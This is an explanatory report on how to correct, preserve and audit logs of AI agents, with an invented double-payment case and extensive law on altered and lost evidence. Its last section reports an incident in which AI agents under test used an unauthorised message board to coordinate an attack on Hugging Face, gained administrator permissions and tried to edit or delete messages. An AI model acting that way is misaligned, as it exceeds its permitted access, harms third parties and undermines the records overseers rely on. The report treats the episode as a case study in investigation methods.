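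The Europeans also argued about who should be told of a mistake. EACH (2020), the clearing houses' association, opposed a duty to notify the authorities promptly of misreporting. It pointed out that they already learn of errors from the error code, and warned that a burdensome duty could discourage companies from investing in the controls that find errors. The final rules still require notice, but mainly for significant problems, such as a fault that affects many reports. This is a sensible compromise, because a regulator needs to know if a clock was wrong for a month but doesn't need a letter about every mistyped digit.

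### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied and ran it. Self-employed sub-postmasters managed the branches, and the Post Office held them responsible for any shortfall in Horizon's figures. It used those figures to prosecute 736 people over almost 15 years, according to The Justice Gap.

In his December 2019 judgment on the technical questions in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete transactions in branch accounts remotely, without the sub-postmaster's knowledge or consent. In the older version of the system, they could insert a transaction that looked as if the branch had entered it. Both the controls on this access and the records of it were inadequate. Until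 2015, the logs for the most powerful user accounts showed when someone had logged on and off but not what they had done in between.

Software faults probably caused more of the false shortfalls than remote changes did. But without a full record of remote changes, nobody could rule one out for a particular branch on a particular day, and the sub-postmasters had no way to find out whether one had been made.

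The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's problems properly or disclose them to defendants, and had in effect left the sub-postmasters to prove that no money was missing. Mayer Brown (2025) puts the number of reported convictions at more than 900. In an unusual step, Parliament quashed convictions in bulk through an Act of 24 May 2024.

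A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report in July 2025, covering the harm to the sub-postmasters and their compensation. Williams concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the older version of Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) links to a dashboard of the inquiry's recommendations, which the government last updated on 13 October.

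No party had both the power to check the accounts and a reason to doubt them. Fujitsu kept the records, could change them and supplied expert evidence about them in court. The Post Office investigated the loss, demanded repayment of the missing money and prosecuted. The sub-postmasters, who had the most to lose, received no notice of changes to their accounts.

The human approver in entry 6 could be in much the same position. If an engineer changed "approves one payment" to "approves two payments" and left no record of the change, the log would wrongly show that she had approved the second payment of 48,200 euros. The company accusing her would control all the evidence she needed for her defence.

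### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law made the sub-postmasters' position worse. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Mason explains in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that, in principle, a defendant needs little evidence to rebut this. The party relying on the computer then has to prove that its evidence is sound. In practice, the sub-postmasters were neither computer experts nor forensic accountants and could not locate the faults, according to *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* in Solicitors Journal.

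The law used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that nobody had misused the computer and that either it was working properly or any fault hadn't affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's advice. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation on reform, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*. It closed that April, and the government has not published an outcome on the consultation page.

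Members of the House of Lords then tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 in February 2026. She withdrew that proposal and offered a more moderate one in March. It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew this too, after talks with the minister, who preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure. The Bill became law on 8 May, according to UK Parliament, without either proposal.

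The main objection to reform is practical. Almost every prosecution now involves a phone, a camera or a database, and the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that the computer worked. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, answered this objection in the March debate, which Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* reproduces. He read from a letter in which the minister said that French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that German systems must meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authentication. He said that none of these countries' courts had stopped functioning as a result.

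Chakrabarti's second version also seems to meet the objection, since most computer evidence would go unchallenged. It wouldn't by itself solve the problem Baroness Kidron raised in the same debate, which is how people can challenge a system's output without proper access to the system.

At the same meeting in May, the rule committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. These are narrower than what the peers had asked for. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them as encouraging compliance with admissibility conditions already in statute, so they would leave the presumption in place. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, still contain nothing on computer evidence. No attempt at reform has yet removed the presumption that helped to convict the sub-postmasters, so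 an English prosecutor could rely on it for an agent's log.

### Rules for an agent's log

A company can protect the people in its logs without waiting for Parliament to legislate. The periods below are suggestions, and a company with simpler logs could shorten them.

| Deadline | What the company does |
|---|---|
| One working day after someone seriously questions an entry | The custodian seals a copy and adds an annotation that the entry is in dispute |
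| Three working days | The company names a proposer and an independent approver, and tells the people whom the entry concerns |
| Ten working days | The proposer submits an amendment, or adds a note on what is still missing and repeats it every ten working days |
| The day of the amendment | The custodian sends a new checkpoint to someone outside the company and notifies everyone known to have received the old version |
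| Every month | The company publishes a count of its amendments |

These deadlines apply to marking a doubt and reporting progress, but deliberately not to reaching a conclusion. Under the stockbrokers' timetable, the correction to entry 5 would have been due at 8 a.m. on Thursday 17 September, but Lind needed the model provider's export and did not finish until Monday 21 September. The earlier deadline would have pushed her towards a guess. A prompt annotation would have warned readers about P's name from the first day.

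**Notice.** If a correction moves blame from one person or team to another, those who could now be blamed should be told before the approver decides. The engineers who run Q should see the evidence against Q and have a few days to answer it. Early notice could tip off someone who has tampered with the log, but the sealed copy limits what they can destroy, and an approver who has specific grounds for suspicion can delay the notice. If nobody is blamed, notice after the correction is enough. It should give the old value, the new value, the reasons for the change and a way to object.

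In the EU, Article 19 of the GDPR already requires a company that corrects or erases personal data in a log to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

**Outside checkpoints.** Whoever holds the checkpoints should be someone the company can't instruct or easily replace, and should raise the alarm if an expected one doesn't arrive. Sending a checkpoint every day, even when nothing has changed, makes a missing one obvious.

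For the run of 14 September, the company would publish that it made two amendments affecting four of the ten original entries, along with one annotation, one reconstruction and one redaction. It should also publish how long corrections took, how many the approver refused, how many an AI system proposed, and how many favoured the company. Entry 12 favoured the company because it cleared the company of making the first payment without approval.

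The company shouldn't set itself a target for the number of amendments. Error-rate limits work for stockbrokers because an outside computer checks for the errors. A company that searches its own logs can lower its count by searching less, and a log with no amendments may be one that nobody has checked. A better measure is the share of entries that an outside auditor finds wrong when comparing a random sample with bank statements, providers' records and other independent sources. The company should publish that share next to the number of amendments.

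## How courts treat altered and missing records

Suppose the supplier in the invented example is an American company that refuses to return the second 48,200 euros. The purchasing company sues in a US federal court and offers agent P's log to prove that a human approved one payment and P made two. The supplier replies that the approver accepted the second payment as well. The original log supports this argument because entry 6 records her approval after both payments, when she could have seen them. The corrected log places her approval before either payment. The company therefore needs the court to believe a correction that it wrote and that favours its case.

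The Federal Rules of Evidence determine whether a jury may see an agent's log. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure cover corrections to sworn testimony and the penalties for losing evidence.

### Showing that the log is genuine

Under Rule 901(a), the party offering an item of evidence (its proponent) must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the proponent claims. Grimm, Capra and Joseph (2017), in *Authenticating Digital Evidence*, consider this standard flexible enough for electronic evidence. A proponent can meet the standard under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the system that made a record and showing that the system produces accurate results.

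Since December 2017, a written certificate has been able to replace the witness who used to give this description. Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates. Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* gives the example of a security system's record of people entering and leaving, which resembles an agent's log. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, if a process of digital identification, usually a hash comparison, confirms the copy. Both rules, reprinted in Judicature's *How Two New Rules for Self-Authentication Will Save You Time and Money*, require a qualified person to sign the certificate and the proponent to notify the other side.

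Machine B's clock was 412 seconds fast on 14 September, so nobody can honestly certify that it recorded accurate times that day. The security engineer can certify that the logging software recorded events as they happened and that the exported copy matches the original. The engineer can then disclose the clock error and the fact that the agent's name came from a shared login. Without these disclosures, the certificate would be false, and the supplier's expert would probably find out.

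Courts don't usually exclude a record just because someone could have changed it. In *United States v. Safavian* (2006), a federal court in Washington rejected that argument against a set of emails and left claims of actual alteration to the jury. But a party that can't explain its own system can still lose. In *In re Vinhnee* (2005), American Express lost a debt claim against a bankrupt cardholder who didn't come to the trial, because its witness knew too little about its computers to show that the account records hadn't changed since the company made them. The appeals panel wanted to know who could access the database, how the company logged changes, and what backups and audits it had. A handbook for trial lawyers by the law firm Jenner also warns that poor security can prevent authentication even when other evidence supports it. Four engineers could edit the purchasing company's log until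 15 September, so the company may need the local files from machines A and B to get it admitted.

### Which entries are hearsay

Hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Courts exclude it unless an exception applies, because the other side can't question the person who made it.

Most of an agent's log isn't hearsay under the current rules, because software wrote it. The leading case is *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), which concerned a Google Earth image with a marker and GPS coordinates. A federal appeals court held that the coordinates were not hearsay if the program had generated them, but would have been if a person had typed them. The court treated possible machine error as a question of authentication.

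The human approval in entry 6 isn't hearsay either, because the company offers it to prove that the approver gave permission, and clicking the button was itself the act of giving permission. An outsider's email in the log saying "the account is correct" would be hearsay if the company used it to prove that the account was correct. If the supplier wrote the email, the company could still use it against the supplier, because the hearsay rules exempt an opposing party's own statements.

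The usual hearsay exception for human statements in company records is Rule 803(6), on business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The company must also have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

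### Corrections written after an incident

R. Lind wrote entry 12, which corrects the approval time, a week after the payment and during an investigation. The entry is her out-of-court statement, so the company needs a hearsay exception to use it as proof of the time. Rule 803(6), the exception for business records, is a poor fit because of *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), in which the Supreme Court held that a railroad's accident report was not made in the regular course of business because it was mainly useful for litigation.

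In that case, a train hit a car at a crossing, and the railroad interviewed the train's engineer two days later. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered his signed statement as a business record. The Supreme Court refused to admit it, although the railroad routinely took such statements, because accident reports, unlike payrolls or bills, were useful mainly "in litigating, not in railroading". If routine were enough, any company could create favourable evidence by regularly recording its own version of events.

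Later courts have admitted some records made after accidents. In *Lewis v. Baker* (1975), a federal appeals court admitted a railroad's injury and inspection reports. The railroad needed such reports for regulatory and business purposes, and the employees who prepared them weren't involved in the accident and had no reason to expect to be sued over it. Lind's position is similar, since she doesn't work in the purchasing team. The company's argument would be stronger if it corrected every wrong clock the same way, including on days when nothing went wrong. Even so, a week is a long delay under a rule that requires a record to be made "at or near the time".

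The safest course is to prove the correction without relying on entry 12. Lind can testify about how she measured the clock error, probably as an expert, because she draws conclusions from technical data. The bank and the model provider can certify their own records. Entry 12 then only needs to show when Lind reached her conclusion. An amendment should cite its sources because a court may disregard the amendment and still admit the sources.

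If Lind worked under the direction of the company's lawyers, the company might want to keep her notes confidential. But the more it insists that she was preparing for a lawsuit, the more entry 12 looks like the engineer's statement in *Palmer*. Using her conclusion in court could also expose the notes. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, intentionally disclosing protected material can waive protection for undisclosed material on the same subject if a court thinks fairness requires considering them together. The company should decide before the investigation begins whether its findings are for the log or for its lawyers.

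The supplier can use the amendments against the company because they are the company's own statements. Rule 407 prevents parties from using later safety improvements as proof of earlier fault, but most courts don't extend this to reports of what went wrong. In a criminal trial, the prosecution would probably have to call Lind herself to testify. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an expert could not pass on an absent analyst's findings to the jury if the analyst had made them as testimony.

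Findings from an official investigation are easier to admit. Rule 803(8) of the *Rules of Evidence* lets parties in civil cases use factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, unless there are signs that they can't be trusted. A jury could therefore read a regulator's written finding that the clock was fast, though it could not read the company's own.

### The stalled rules on AI evidence

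The federal rules of evidence don't fully address the reliability of opinions that software produces. Rule 702 requires an expert witness to show that her methods are reliable, but it may not apply if a technician merely prints out a program's answer. In an abstract reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin argues that no rule squarely prevents this testimony, and proposes to solve the problem through hearsay law.

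The judiciary's advisory committee instead proposed a new Rule 707, which it published for comment in August 2025. The rule would have applied Rule 702's standards to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. Many commenters found "machine-generated" too broad, and some thought the rule premature. On 7 May 2026 the committee revised the draft but decided not to republish it for now, according to its chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. The revised version covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests, would be enough only in exceptional circumstances.

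Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. When the federal courts opened a new round of public comment in August, the only evidence rules included were Rules 104 and 902, according to U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). The lawyers' group LCJ wrote in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the committee planned an October symposium on whether the AI rules were needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario's civil rules committee, by contrast, is drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text that same month, according to Wilbur (2026),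 in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

Rule 707 probably wouldn't have applied to most of an agent's log. Entry 7, for example, records that P made a payment, which isn't an expert's opinion. An automatic grader's verdict, such as "complied with payment policy", is much closer to one. The draft's explanatory note would have judges consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A company that offers a grader's verdict in court should expect these questions even without the rule.

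The committee is also holding a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes in reserve. A party that alleges fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fabricated. The proponent would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets. Furman reports that only fifteen judges in a survey had dealt with deepfake issues. The draft covers only fabrication by generative AI, so a log entry that an engineer falsified by hand would not trigger the higher standard, even though it would be just as deceptive.

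### When the court needs the original

Under Rules 1001 to 1004 of the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2021), a party ordinarily has to produce the original to prove what a document contains. The rules count any printout of electronic data as an original if it accurately reflects the data. A copy that accurately reproduces the original is usually just as admissible, unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity or admitting the copy would be unfair in the circumstances.

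If a log has been overwritten, a printout made today accurately reflects what the database contains now, but the company is trying to prove what the log contained on 14 September. If the originals no longer exist, Rule 1004 allows other evidence of their contents, such as a screenshot or the testimony of someone who read them, unless the proponent lost or destroyed the originals in bad faith. Under Rule 1008, the jury decides disputes about whether an earlier version existed and whether the other evidence reflects it accurately.

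These rules apply only to proof of the log's contents. The approver can testify from memory that she approved one payment, whether or not the log still exists. If she refreshes her memory from the corrected log before testifying, then under Rule 612 the court can let the supplier inspect the log and question her about it.

The log viewer's corrected view can help explain the case to a jury, and the company can ask to show it as an illustrative aid under Rule 107, in force since December 2024. An aid isn't evidence, and jurors normally can't take it into their deliberations, so the company still has to get the original entries admitted.

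### Explaining an alteration

Under section 1402 of California's Evidence Code, a party that offers a document as evidence must explain any actual or apparent alteration made after the document's execution in a part that is material to the dispute. The party can show that someone else made the change without its agreement, that the people affected consented, that the change was otherwise proper or innocent, or that it didn't alter the meaning. Without such an explanation, the party can't use the document as evidence.

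"Execution" usually means signing, so the section fits contracts better than logs. If a California court did apply it to an overwritten log, the company would have to explain how the approval time became 09:13:48. A clock correction could be a good explanation, since an honest correction is a proper change, but the company would need evidence for it. If the company had appended an amendment instead, it could argue that it altered nothing. The company probably wouldn't have to explain removing the customer's address from entry 2, because the address isn't material to whether P paid twice.

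Unlike California's Evidence Code, the federal rules have no section requiring a party to account for material alterations to a record it offers as evidence. A federal judge considers a suspected alteration as part of authentication and otherwise leaves it to the jury, so the same overwritten log might be excluded in a California state court and admitted in a federal one. A company can't know where someone will sue, so it should be able to explain every change to its logs.

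### How witnesses correct their testimony

American civil procedure also uses appended corrections. In a deposition, a witness answers lawyers' questions under oath before the trial, and a court reporter produces a transcript. Rule 30(e) in the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2022) allows the witness or a party to request a review of the transcript. If they do so in time, the witness has 30 days after learning that the transcript is available to list any changes "in form or substance", give reasons and sign the list. The reporter attaches the list to the transcript and leaves the original answers unchanged.

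Courts disagree about how far witnesses can change their deposition answers. In *Podell v. Citicorp Diners Club* (1997), a man suing over his credit records changed some of his answers and argued that only the new ones counted. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held that the original answers remained part of the record and that the other side could read them out at trial. Judges in that circuit generally don't examine whether the reasons for a change are convincing.

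The Seventh Circuit, based in Chicago, is stricter. In *Thorn v. Sundstrand Aerospace* (2000), an age-discrimination case, it ruled out changes that contradict the transcript unless they plausibly correct a transcription error, such as a missing "not". The concern is that a witness could give a damaging answer under oath and later, with a lawyer's help, replace it with a better one. Several other appeals courts also restrict contradictory changes, although some give trial judges discretion to allow them.

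The approach in *Podell* suits logs better. Many corrections to a log contradict the original entry and depend on records that others can check, whereas a witness's changed answer may depend only on her word. Keeping both versions also removes most of the advantage of a dishonest change, because the other side can show the jury the original. But *Thorn* is useful to anyone writing an amendment because it separates recording errors from new accounts. "The logging software took the wrong name from a shared login" describes a recording error. "The approver now remembers approving both payments" is a new account by an interested person, and belongs in an annotation under her own name.

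### When data is lost

Spoliation means destroying, altering or failing to preserve evidence that one had a duty to keep. In federal civil cases, Civil Rule 37(e) governs the penalties for spoliation of electronic data, and judges apply it in steps. The current version of the rule took effect on 1 December 2015 under an order in the Supreme Court of the United States' *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2015).

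| The judge's question | If the answer is no | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| Should the party have preserved the data for an expected or current lawsuit? | No penalty under this rule | Next question |
| Did it lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps? | No penalty under this rule | Next question |
| Is the data impossible to restore or replace? | No penalty under this rule | The two questions below |
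| Did the loss prejudice the other side? | No curative measures | Measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice |
| Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? | No severe penalties | The judge may presume the data was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against the party |

Suppose the records manager forgot machine B when she suspended deletion, and its local files were deleted on 28 September. Lind had used those files to measure the clock error, so the supplier can no longer check her figure of 412 seconds. The company already knew about the double payment, so it probably had a duty to preserve the files.

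The rule requires only reasonable steps, so a company that loses data in a flood despite sensible precautions has not broken it. Forgetting one of the two machines in the incident would be hard to defend. Google took a greater risk during antitrust litigation over its app store by letting each employee decide whether to save internal chats, which otherwise disappeared after 24 hours. In 2023 a federal judge in California found that this fell far short of Google's duty to preserve evidence, and told jurors in the case they could infer that the lost chats were unfavourable to Google.

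The next step would help the company if a backup of the files existed, because data that survives elsewhere isn't lost. The model provider's export would replace some of the missing evidence, since it also shows a 412-second difference for one request. It would not replace machine B's system messages, which were the evidence that the clock hadn't jumped.

If the judge decides that the loss harms the supplier's case, she could let both sides tell the jury about it, order the company to pay the supplier's costs, or bar the company from relying on the corrected time. Without the corrected time, the company could lose the argument about the second payment.

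For the most severe penalties, the judge or jury has to find that the company meant to deprive the supplier of the files. Even serious carelessness isn't enough, as the Second Circuit confirmed in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), a case about lost video from a police Taser. New York's state courts, however, can allow an adverse inference for negligence.

People rarely admit such an intention, so courts infer it. In *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, listed three signs of intent: the timing of the deletion, active steps to delete, and selective preservation. It upheld the dismissal of the plaintiff's case because she had deleted text messages with her co-workers. In 2023, the Eleventh Circuit upheld a penalty against the construction company Skanska, which had lost data from several employees' phones and had no good explanation for failing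 to take basic steps to preserve it. If the purchasing company preserved machine A's files, which help its case, and lost machine B's, a judge could reasonably suspect that the loss was intentional.

The company didn't lose any entries from the ninety seconds before entry 9, because the software never wrote any, and Rule 37(e) doesn't oblige anyone to create records. Turning off an agent's logging after a dispute begins would still be dangerous. In *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2020), a court ordered a self-driving car company to preserve evidence, but the company left automatic email deletion on and moved its staff to an app with disappearing messages, and the judge decided the case against it.

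### Whether altered data counts as lost

Rule 37(e) refers to data that is "lost", and it isn't obvious that this includes altered data. In *CAT3 v. Black Lineage* (2016), a trademark dispute in New York, the plaintiffs had produced emails with altered addresses that supported their case. An expert recovered the originals, and the plaintiffs argued that nothing was lost. The judge disagreed because having two conflicting versions cast doubt on both. He barred the plaintiffs from using their version to prove the disputed point and ordered them to pay costs. He added that even without the rule, he could have punished them under the court's inherent power to deal with abuse.

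Other courts rely on that inherent power when a party invents evidence. In *Rossbach v. Montefiore Medical Center* (2023), the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a harassment case because the plaintiff had fabricated an image of a text message. One clue was an emoji in a style that the phone she claimed to have used could not display.

*CAT3* reasoned that the existence of two versions casts doubt on both. That reasoning is weaker if someone can prove which version is the original, for example by using a hash that an outside auditor has held since before the change. A company that overwrote its log but kept a sealed copy could therefore argue that it had lost nothing. A court could still use its inherent power to punish the company for knowingly presenting the overwritten version as the original.

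Courts don't seem to have ruled yet on an altered AI agent log. The 2025 and 2026 rulings in the newspapers' case against OpenAI were about preserving and handing over ChatGPT conversations. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the newspapers sought the legal fees they had spent getting "improperly withheld" evidence, according to MTSU's *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*. Rule 37(e) covers lost electronic evidence, so it isn't the natural basis for penalizing a party that withholds evidence and later produces it. Other parts of Rule 37 cover parties that disobey orders or fail to disclose evidence.

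### When changing a log is a crime

Under section 1519 of title 18 of the US Code, a person who knowingly alters, destroys or falsifies a record, or makes a false entry in one, can go to prison for up to 20 years. The section applies only if the person intends to obstruct or influence a federal investigation, the administration of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction, or a bankruptcy case. Congress passed it in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron.

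Falsifying a record can be a crime even if no investigation has begun. In *United States v. Gray* (2011), guards at a private detention centre wrote false reports about their use of force against a detainee. The Second Circuit upheld their convictions without requiring proof that a federal investigation was under way or imminent.

Lind's amendments are clearly not this offence, because she believes them and has evidence for them. An engineer who changes "one payment" to "two payments" to mislead a tax inspector may well commit it. Appending the change instead of overwriting the original would not be a defence, because a knowingly false amendment is a false entry. Section 1519 doesn't cover an ordinary lawsuit between two companies, but section 1512(c) makes it a crime to corruptly alter a record to keep it from being used in an official proceeding, which includes a federal trial.

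Section 268 of Germany's Criminal Code suits machine logs unusually well. Anyone who forges or falsifies a "technical recording" to deceive in legal matters can be imprisoned for up to five years. The term covers records of events that a device produces at least partly by itself and that serve to prove a legally relevant fact. The section also covers interfering with the recording process, so an engineer who deliberately set machine B's clock wrong to deceive a court could be guilty without editing an entry.

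### The EU Product Liability Directive

In most of the EU, a person who sues a company has much less access to its files than they would in the United States. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, narrows this gap for people harmed by defective products. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and it applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

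A claimant first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption. The claimant still has to prove the damage and, unless another presumption applies, that the defect caused it.

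Suppose a consumer's AI assistant deletes her family photographs. The Directive covers this loss because it lets people claim for the destruction of data they don't use for professional purposes. She asks for the assistant's log, and the maker replies that it deleted the log a month ago. The Directive doesn't make clear whether a company can "fail to disclose" what it no longer has. It requires disclosure of evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a maker that deleted the log under an ordinary schedule could argue that it had nothing to disclose. That argument would be much weaker if the maker deleted the log after she complained. An overwritten log raises a similar doubt, because the maker would disclose something, but not the evidence she asked for.

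The presumption is easier to trigger than an American adverse inference because the claimant doesn't have to prove that the maker intended to hide anything. It is also narrower, because only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage. Neither the supplier nor the purchasing company could use the Directive in their dispute over 48,200 euros. Courts can also require a defendant to present its evidence in an easily understandable form. A maker that keeps both the original entries and a corrected view could meet such an order with little extra work.

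### Three versions of the invented log

The purchasing company could bring any of three versions of the log to court. The untouched version contains the ten original entries, including the wrong times and the wrong name. In the overwritten version, someone has replaced the times on entries 3 to 6 and the name on entry 5 without keeping a record of the old values. The amended version contains the ten original entries followed by Lind's amendments.

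| Issue | Untouched | Overwritten | Amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate under Rule 902(13) | Possible, if it discloses the clock error and the shared login | Not honestly possible for the log of 14 September | Possible for the original entries |
| Hearsay | Hardly any | The five new values are statements by whoever typed them | The amendments are, if the company uses them as proof |
| Original | Available | Gone, unless a copy survives | Available |
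| Alteration to explain in California | None | Five values | Arguably none |
| Loss under Rule 37(e) | None | Likely, if no copy survives and the duty to preserve had begun | None |
| Approval time that the jury sees | 09:20:40 | 09:13:48 | 09:20:40, and 09:13:48 if Lind testifies or the court admits entry 12 |

Although the overwritten log shows the right time, it is the worst of the three. The supplier's lawyer will ask who changed it, when and why, and the company can't show what it said before. If the company calls Lind to prove that the clock was fast, her testimony will also prove that someone altered the log. The local files on machine B could solve this problem, because they still show the original times and let her repeat the measurement.

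The untouched log does better in court than one might expect, because Lind can give the jury the same evidence about the clock and the supplier can't accuse anyone of altering the log. Leaving the log uncorrected mostly harms people who rely on the wrong times before any trial.

In court, the amended log mainly helps to show when Lind recorded the clock error. If the supplier's lawyer suggests that she invented the error after the lawsuit began, Rule 801(d)(1)(B) lets the company answer with an earlier statement that agrees with her testimony, such as entry 12. The checkpoint that the auditor received on 21 September proves that she had written the entry by then. However, in *Tome v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court required the earlier statement to have been made before the motive to lie arose. The supplier can reply that the company had that motive as soon as it noticed that 48,200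 euros were missing, which was before Lind began her work.

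## Checking a log that has been corrected

In the lawsuit over the second 48,200 euros, the supplier hires an expert, J. Okafor, to examine the purchasing company's amended log. He receives the ten original entries, with two fields of entry 2 removed, and five entries that the company added on 21 and 23 September. Okafor has to decide which statements about the payment to rely on, and he has no reason to trust the people who wrote the corrections. He starts with the original entries, because an amendment is of little use if someone may have changed the entry it amends.

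### From the checkpoints to the amendments

Okafor asks the outside auditor for the checkpoints directly, so he doesn't depend on the company's copies. The auditor holds one from 15 September, covering ten entries, and one from 21 September, covering fourteen. For a long log, Okafor would also ask for a consistency proof between the two. Because of the redaction in entry 2, he also needs access to the sealed copy, or must rely on the auditor's letter about it. If the hashes match, nobody has changed the original entries since 15 September, though someone could have changed them before then.

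Next, Okafor confirms that all ten original entries are still there. Their numbers run from 1 to 10 without a break, and the hash in each amendment matches the entry it refers to. But the collector numbers entries as they arrive, so an event that never reached it leaves no gap. Okafor therefore compares the collector's entries with the local files from machines A and B. An entry that appears only in a local file was either lost on the way to the collector or disappeared from it later.

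He then replays the amendments to see what the log showed at different times. Just before the first payment, the log contained at most entries 1 to 6, and the approval in entry 6 was timestamped more than six minutes in the future. Anyone who compared that timestamp with a working clock could have spotted the fault. By that evening the log had all ten entries, and the payments appeared to come before the approval. Today's version puts the approval before the payments and has Q's name in entry 5.

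The older versions are the fair basis for judging decisions made at the time, such as a manager's decision to suspend P. Replay also tests the company's software. If the log viewer displays a value that appears in neither an original entry nor an amendment, someone has made an unrecorded change. If an amendment's "old value" doesn't match the value at that point in the replay, an earlier amendment is probably missing.

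### Testing the log against outside records

A log can pass all these checks and still be false, so Okafor compares it with records he gets directly from the bank, the payment service and the model provider. He can check all ten entries, but in a log of thousands he would need a random sample, which he should draw himself. It should include entries that nobody corrected, because the company found errors only where it looked.

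Checking each log entry against outside records can reveal false entries, but to find missing ones, an auditor has to start from the outside records. For example, he can ask the bank for every payment to a supplier in September and look for each one in the log.

Investigators used this second approach on a much larger scale in August 2026. The month before, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports METR's examination of the records. The investigators had the messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which are logs of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

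To check whether transcripts were missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the action that posted it. They found the action for 93, linked another six to agents whose transcripts they had without finding the exact action, and could not link the last one to any of these agents. If agents with missing transcripts had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have included at most one of theirs only about 4% of the time. The result supports the investigators' belief that they had the transcripts of nearly all the agents on the board.

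Reconstructed values need their own test. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They then hid known times one at a time and predicted each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and most predictions had a close neighbour. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

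Okafor can check Lind's clock correction the same way, by leaving out each of her three shared events in turn. The average of the other two predicts the omitted one to within two seconds.

### Missing ranges and who gained

Okafor has to correct the clocks before he looks for unusually long intervals. Under the corrected times, the only gap longer than 19 seconds is the ninety seconds before entry 9. Under the original times, the sorted log also has two false gaps, one of 62 seconds after entry 2 and one of more than four minutes before entry 3.

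Activity missing from one log can still show up in another. Some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts ended early, and others lost activity when the system reset an agent's working environment and memory to an earlier state. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts from nearly all of the agents, but they estimate that these covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The board preserved messages from the missing periods. One agent remarked in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending messages it had evidently written.

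For every change and every gap, Okafor asks who gained from it and whether they could have caused it. The investigators asked this about the message board. They found agents that had tried to delete or edit messages, but none that had succeeded, and they saw little reason for agents to want to. They concluded that the board was probably intact, but they couldn't be sure. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, and it says agents had gained administrator permissions on the system behind the board by 19 July. The investigators had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

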